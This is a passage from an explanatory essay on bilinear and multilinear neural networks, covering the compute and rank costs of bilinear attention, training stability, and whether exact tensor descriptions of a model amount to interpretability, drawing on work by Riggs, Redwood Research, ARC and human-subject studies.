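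The decay mask isn't a polynomial, so adding it would take a model outside the tensor framework. But the convolution is linear, so a tensor model could use it and might get much of the same benefit. When Mongaras and Larson used exponentials of the scores instead of squares, their model outperformed ordinary softmax attention, so the additions probably account for some of the squared version's good performance.

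### The cost of long texts

Softmax attention compares every pair of positions in a text, which takes roughly n²d multiplications per head for n tokens and heads of dimension d. Bilinear attention can avoid these comparisons.

A bilinear head weights each pair of positions by the product of two dot products, (q·k)(q′·k′), where q and q′ are queries and k and k′ are keys. This product equals a single dot product between two longer vectors. The first contains the product of each entry of q with each entry of q′, and the second does the same for k and k′. For example, let q = (1, 2), q′ = (2, 1), k = (3, 1) and k′ = (1, 4). The two dot products are 5 and 6, and their product is 30. The longer vectors are (2, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 12, 1, 4), and their dot product is also 30.

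Each longer vector has d² entries. As the model processes a text, it can multiply each position's long key vector by its value vector and add the result to a running table of d² × d numbers. It then multiplies the table by the position's long query vector to get the output there. This takes about d³ multiplications per position, or nd³ for a text of n positions, so the amount of computation is linear in the text's length but cubic in the head's dimension.

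The two methods need the same number of multiplications when n = d², which is 16,384 tokens for d = 128, a common choice. (Riggs mistakenly gives 1,600.) For a million tokens, the running table needs about 61 times fewer multiplications than comparing all pairs. For 2,048 tokens it needs eight times as many, so it would be better to compute bilinear attention pair by pair too.

The table can also save memory when a model generates text. Softmax attention keeps a key and a value for each of the n earlier tokens, or 2 × n × d numbers per head, while the table always holds d³ numbers. With d = 128, the table is smaller once the text is longer than 8,192 tokens.

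These counts don't determine the actual speed, because moving data around a graphics card also takes time. FlashAttention, a widely used program for softmax attention, still compares every pair, but it is fast because it computes the scores in small blocks, which requires less data movement.

### What bilinear attention gives up

Bilinear attention patterns have rank at most d² because the longer vectors have only d² entries. The causal mask can raise the rank of the whole pattern, but not of the part where a later passage attends to an earlier one.

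Suppose a head has to copy a passage, with each position in the copy attending only to the matching position in the original. That part of the attention pattern is an identity matrix, whose rank equals the length of the passage. A bilinear head with d = 128 can't produce this pattern exactly for a passage of more than 16,384 tokens, whereas a softmax head can approximate it as closely as we like. This limit starts to matter at about the length where bilinear attention begins to take less compute than softmax attention.

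Softmax is also better at picking out one token among many, even in shorter texts. If a relevant token has a score of 10 and 10,000 others each have a score of 1, softmax gives the relevant token about 45% of the total weight. If both of a bilinear head's score tables contain the same scores, the relevant token gets a weight of 10 × 10 = 100 and the others get 1 each, so the relevant token has only about 1% of the total. The head can avoid this by learning to give irrelevant tokens scores very close to zero. Riggs reports that bilinear attention does spread its weight over more tokens than softmax.

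### Keeping training stable

Bilinear layers can make training unstable because they multiply the input by itself. If the input to a stack of ReLU layers without biases is 10% too large, the output is also 10% too large, however many layers there are. In a stack of bilinear layers, the error grows with the degree of the polynomial the stack computes, which doubles with each layer. After three layers the output is 2.1 times too large, and after twelve it is more than 10¹⁶⁹ times too large.

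Skip connections don't prevent this. If each layer adds x² to x, an input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five layers, 3,263,442. If each layer adds ReLU(x) instead, the result is 32. Gradients grow too, because the derivative of x² is 2x. A large activation therefore causes a large change to the weights, which can make the next activations even larger.

Bilinear attention is even more sensitive to the size of its input, because its output has degree five, so doubling the input multiplies the output by 32. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the value vectors, so its output is never longer than the longest of them.

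Models usually avoid this growth by normalising the vector before each layer, so every layer's input has about the same length. SwiGLU models need normalisation too, because swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and the layer then behaves like a bilinear one. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers therefore adds little risk as long as the normalisation stays. An exactly multilinear model has to be trained without normalisation, which is difficult.

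Shallow models can be trained without normalising each vector separately. The one-layer language model in *Weight-based Decomposition* had no normalisation, and Dooms and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to four bilinear layers by dividing all vectors by one average length. It's unclear whether this would be enough for a large language model, because dividing by an average does little to control a single unusually long vector.

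Some evidence also suggests that higher powers are harder to train. *Reading Why* (2026) describes text classifiers with polynomial attention. A version that used the fourth power of the attention weights diverged at the highest learning rate tested, where a softmax model still trained, though poorly. A version that used squares was about as accurate as the fourth-power one, with less than a third of the degree. The models were small, and the learning-rate test used one run per setting.

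### When data are scarce

If a bilinear model needs 6% more data, one can train it for longer, provided there is more data. Dooms and colleagues warn that repeating the same data may not close the gap. In their experiments, ReLU networks improved with more passes through the training images, but bilinear ones sometimes didn't, though they give no figures for this. The two-point gap between their house-number classifiers appeared even with the dataset's large set of extra training images.

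This weakness could matter for the uses that Riggs has in mind. He doubts that anyone would build a leading general-purpose model from tensor networks if they were 50% less efficient at scale. He thinks they could still be worthwhile as smaller models for single tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as driving a car. Some of these tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease, have little training data.

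## Does an exact description of a model amount to understanding it?

We can use a multilinear model's weights to write its whole function as one tensor and calculate with it exactly. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what we want from the description. Such a description is enough to prove some facts about the model, but nobody has yet used one to explain in words how a language model of any size works.

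### Exact claims and measurable errors

One reason to answer yes is that if we prove that a multilinear model ignores a direction, or that two such models compute the same function, the result holds for every input.

We can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the difference between two weight tensors is a valid weight tensor. So if we write an explanation as a simpler multilinear model, we can subtract it from the original and study the remainder. Suppose a layer computes x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃² and we explain it as "it multiplies x₁ by x₂". The remainder, 0.1x₃², is exactly what the explanation misses. On standard Gaussian inputs, its average square is 0.03, compared with 1.03 for the full output, so the explanation misses about 3% of the output's average square.

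Explanations of ordinary networks often come without such a figure. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt complain that researchers tend to find one mechanism behind a behaviour and present it as the explanation, without checking how much of the behaviour it produces. Redwood Research, their AI safety organisation, developed a way to score explanations and tried it on several proposed over the years. The scores were much lower than Redwood had expected.

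An explanation with a small error isn't necessarily short. The full tensor has zero error but is no easier to read than the weights.

### What advocates still can't read

Riggs, who advocates tensor models, wrote in 2026 that he couldn't yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), so he couldn't present them as a safe alternative to standard models. He was also finding it very hard to reverse engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, even with all the algebra available. This is one researcher's informal report, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

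Redwood had run into similar trouble by late 2022. Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this task because it accounts for a fairly large share of a model's loss, not because it looked easy. He rewrote the models as sums of first-order terms (the effect of each word alone), second-order terms (the effect of each pair of words) and so on. The method worked better on polynomial language models, so he used those too.

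He made some progress, but he found a mess of small rules. The models added up evidence from single words, then made corrections that depended on combinations of words. One rule gave capitalised words more attention. He saw no easy way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except to train another model.

The number of terms was also a problem. A text of 100 tokens contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, and Greenblatt recalls that it was hard to make the fifth-order calculations efficient enough to run. Writing a polynomial model as a tree of small tensors avoids listing the terms, but it wouldn't obviously have shortened Greenblatt's collection of rules.

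Shlegeris doubts that neural networks contain groups of activations that can be treated as units, the way biologists treat proteins. Biologists can do this because a protein's parts are physically joined, and so affect one another far more than they affect the rest of the cell. If he is right, any description of a network that is much simpler than its matrix multiplications will leave out a lot.

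Even the split into orders involves a choice of data distribution. *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd*, by MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, divides any function into its average, the separate contribution of each input, the interaction of each pair, and so on. Take the product xy, where x and y vary independently and average 2 and 3. For the input (5, 4), the output of 20 splits into an average of 6, a contribution of 9 from x, a contribution of 2 from y and an interaction of 3. If x and y both averaged 0, the interaction for the same input would be the whole 20.

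### One tensor, three sets of parts

Suppose we give up on listing terms and decompose the tensor instead. We then have to choose a kind of decomposition:

- CP writes the tensor as a sum of products, each with its own output direction.
- Tucker picks perpendicular directions for every index, and a smaller core tensor records how strongly they combine.
- A block-term decomposition of the type LL1 groups the products that share an output direction, so each part is one output direction with an interaction matrix of limited rank.

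Take a layer with the outputs y₁ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² and y₂ = x₃². All three methods reproduce it exactly, but with different parts:

| Method | What each part computes | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| CP | x₁² | (1, 0) |
| | x₂² | (1, 0) |
| | x₃² | (1, 1) |
| Tucker | 0.92(x₁² + x₂²) + 1.31x₃² | (0.92, 0.38) |
| | −0.38(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.54x₃² | (−0.38, 0.92) |
| Block terms | x₁² + x₂² | (1, 0) |
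| | x₃² | (1, 1) |

(For Tucker, the table shows the core already multiplied out.)

The same tensor can have different meaningful parts, depending on what the inputs stand for. If x₁ and x₂ are an object's speeds towards the east and north, x₁² + x₂² is the square of its overall speed, and the block terms keep this sum together. CP splits it into two terms, and could just as well have split it along north-east and north-west. If x₁ measures brightness and x₂ measures sharpness, we would probably want them separate, as in CP.

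Tucker's parts mix the two computations because (1, 0) and (1, 1) aren't at right angles. But its first part contains 85% of the tensor's squared norm, while each block term contains half, so Tucker is the best of the three for shrinking the layer.

We also have to choose the rank of the blocks. If we allow rank three, we can use one block per output, with x₁² + x₂² + x₃² in one and x₃² in the other. The eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues starts from these blocks. Uniqueness conditions such as Kruskal's don't help with these choices, because they apply within one kind of decomposition. Riggs leans towards block terms because he thinks products with the same output direction belong together, but he says he has struggled to find any decomposition with meaningful parts.

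### Few directions or few connections

Most of the methods for multilinear models simplify them by lowering the rank, or keeping only a few directions. A person may care more about sparsity, where each part connects to few others. The identity matrix with 1,000 rows has the highest possible rank even though only one entry in 1,000 is nonzero, while a matrix of the same size filled with ones has rank 1 and no zeros.

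Rotating a matrix's inputs doesn't change its rank but usually fills in its zeros. A method that looks only for low rank can therefore return directions that all depend on one another. This is how a model can have few directions on each connection and still have dense links between layers.

Sparsity can also mean that few parts are active at a time. A model that stores 10,000 unrelated facts may need a high rank, but explaining one answer may take only one fact. *PolySAE* combines this kind of sparsity with low rank in a sparse autoencoder for ordinary networks. Few dictionary features are active at once, as usual, but they can also interact through a low-rank tensor. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds its features together, so it can't distinguish "Starbucks" as a combination of "star" and "coffee" from a text where both concepts merely occur without a separate entry for the company.

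### More features than dimensions

Vectors with n entries can point in at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Many researchers think that networks represent more than n features by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition.

A small example shows what this does to eigenvectors. Put three features in a plane, 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

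A bilinear layer can tell them apart perfectly if they occur one at a time. The output x₁² − x₂²/3 is 1 for f₁ and 0 for the other two, and rotated versions of this formula detect f₂ and f₃. The interaction matrix of this output has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first is f₁, but the second matches none of the features. It has the eigenvalue −⅓ and only cancels the first eigenvector's response to f₂ and f₃, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as a concept.

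The hidden units' weights don't match the features either. The same output factors into (x₁ + x₂/√3)(x₁ − x₂/√3), so a single unit can compute it. That unit's two weight vectors are perpendicular to f₂ and f₃ respectively, and neither points along any feature.

The scheme fails when features occur together. Because f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃ and the layer gives the same output for x and −x, it responds to f₁ and f₂ together as if only f₃ were present. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together, which depends on the data. We can't tell from the weights alone whether three overlapping features or two perpendicular ones better describe this layer.

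### Simulating a model and taking it apart

So far we have used "understanding" loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two meanings of a transparent model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from an input and the parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

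An exact description of a model does little to help a person work through its computation by hand. The digit classifier of Pearce and colleagues needs about 930,000 multiplications per image, which would take a person almost eleven days at one per second. Even a purely linear classifier for the same images needs 7,840 multiplications, which would take more than two hours. For similar reasons, Lipton denies that linear models are inherently interpretable, and says that one with very many inputs can be less transparent than a small neural network.

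Multilinear algebra is more helpful for taking a model apart, but Lipton's definition requires each part to make sense to a person, and an exact split doesn't guarantee this. He also warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Suppressor variables cause similar trouble. Researchers still use his distinction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can simulate them.

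Both properties can be measured by asking people questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulation with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposition with questions about what happens as one variable moves through an interval. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) gave people the coefficients of a logistic model and of a linear approximation to it, without telling them what type of model either was. Participants then predicted which way each output would move when one input changed, and by how much.

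In a linear model, a coefficient gives both the direction and the size of an input's effect on the output. In a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, it gives only the direction, because the size depends on the starting probability. Raising the sum by 1 can lift the probability from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%. In a bilinear model, one coefficient may not even give the direction, since raising x₁ raises x₁x₂ when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative.

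### What people do with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a linear model helps people use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In the first experiment, some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

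People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the predictions. (A bilinear layer with eight inputs has 36 coefficients for each output.)

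The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. Later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Did seeing the coefficients make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
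| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits the fourth experiment, in which a warning drew people's attention back to the combination.

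The participants were laypeople making quick estimates with one kind of model, so the results may not apply to specialists. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves saw from the coefficient for bathrooms that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and they designed the unusual apartments accordingly. A researcher who studies a bilinear layer has time to look for flaws in the same way, but someone who has to act on a model's output may learn little from the weights.

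### Explanations for computers

Perhaps people don't need to understand the description if a computer can use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for explanations, written in a formal language, that may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate, for example, the network's average output.

ARC also has a strict test for full understanding. An explanation's score is about one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that someone had to check, plus the bits of surprise that remain about the model's performance. The model is fully understood if this score is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. An exact description can fail this test because it is too long.

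ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, most of which haven't yet been explained well enough to pass the test. One with ten parameters finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, and ARC's explanation of it took about 40 bits and predicted its error rate of 1 in 13,000. ARC more or less understands another with 32 parameters. A third, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but they couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

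These networks use ReLU, so part of the difficulty comes from their many linear regions. A multilinear version wouldn't have these regions, and we could calculate the average of any polynomial in its outputs exactly for Gaussian inputs, although this might take a lot of computation. But accuracy depends on which output is largest, which isn't a polynomial function of the outputs, so even the exact tensor wouldn't give us the accuracy ARC wants.

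### Is the difficulty in the model or in our concepts?

Riggs responds to these difficulties by arguing that bilinear layers are the easier case. If researchers can't explain how a model does a task even with these layers, he says, they are confused about something fundamental, but at least the layers are easy to analyse.

This is a good argument for using multilinear models as a test bed. When an explanation of an ordinary network fails, the cause may be the nonlinear functions, an approximation, or a wrong idea of what the parts are. An exact tensor rules out the first two. If Greenblatt's rules for "is" and "was" were written as a tensor, one could subtract them from a polynomial model and see what was left. If each new rule removed only a little more, the model would probably be a large collection of small rules. If another decomposition accounted for as much of the model with only a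 few parts, the problem would have been the original choice of parts.

The test can show that a short, accurate explanation exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none does. Hillar and Lim include finding the smallest number of terms in a CP decomposition among their NP-hard problems, so a search could easily miss a short explanation.

Lessons from the test bed may also carry over only partly. Riggs expects bilinear attention to differ more from softmax attention than bilinear layers do from SwiGLU.
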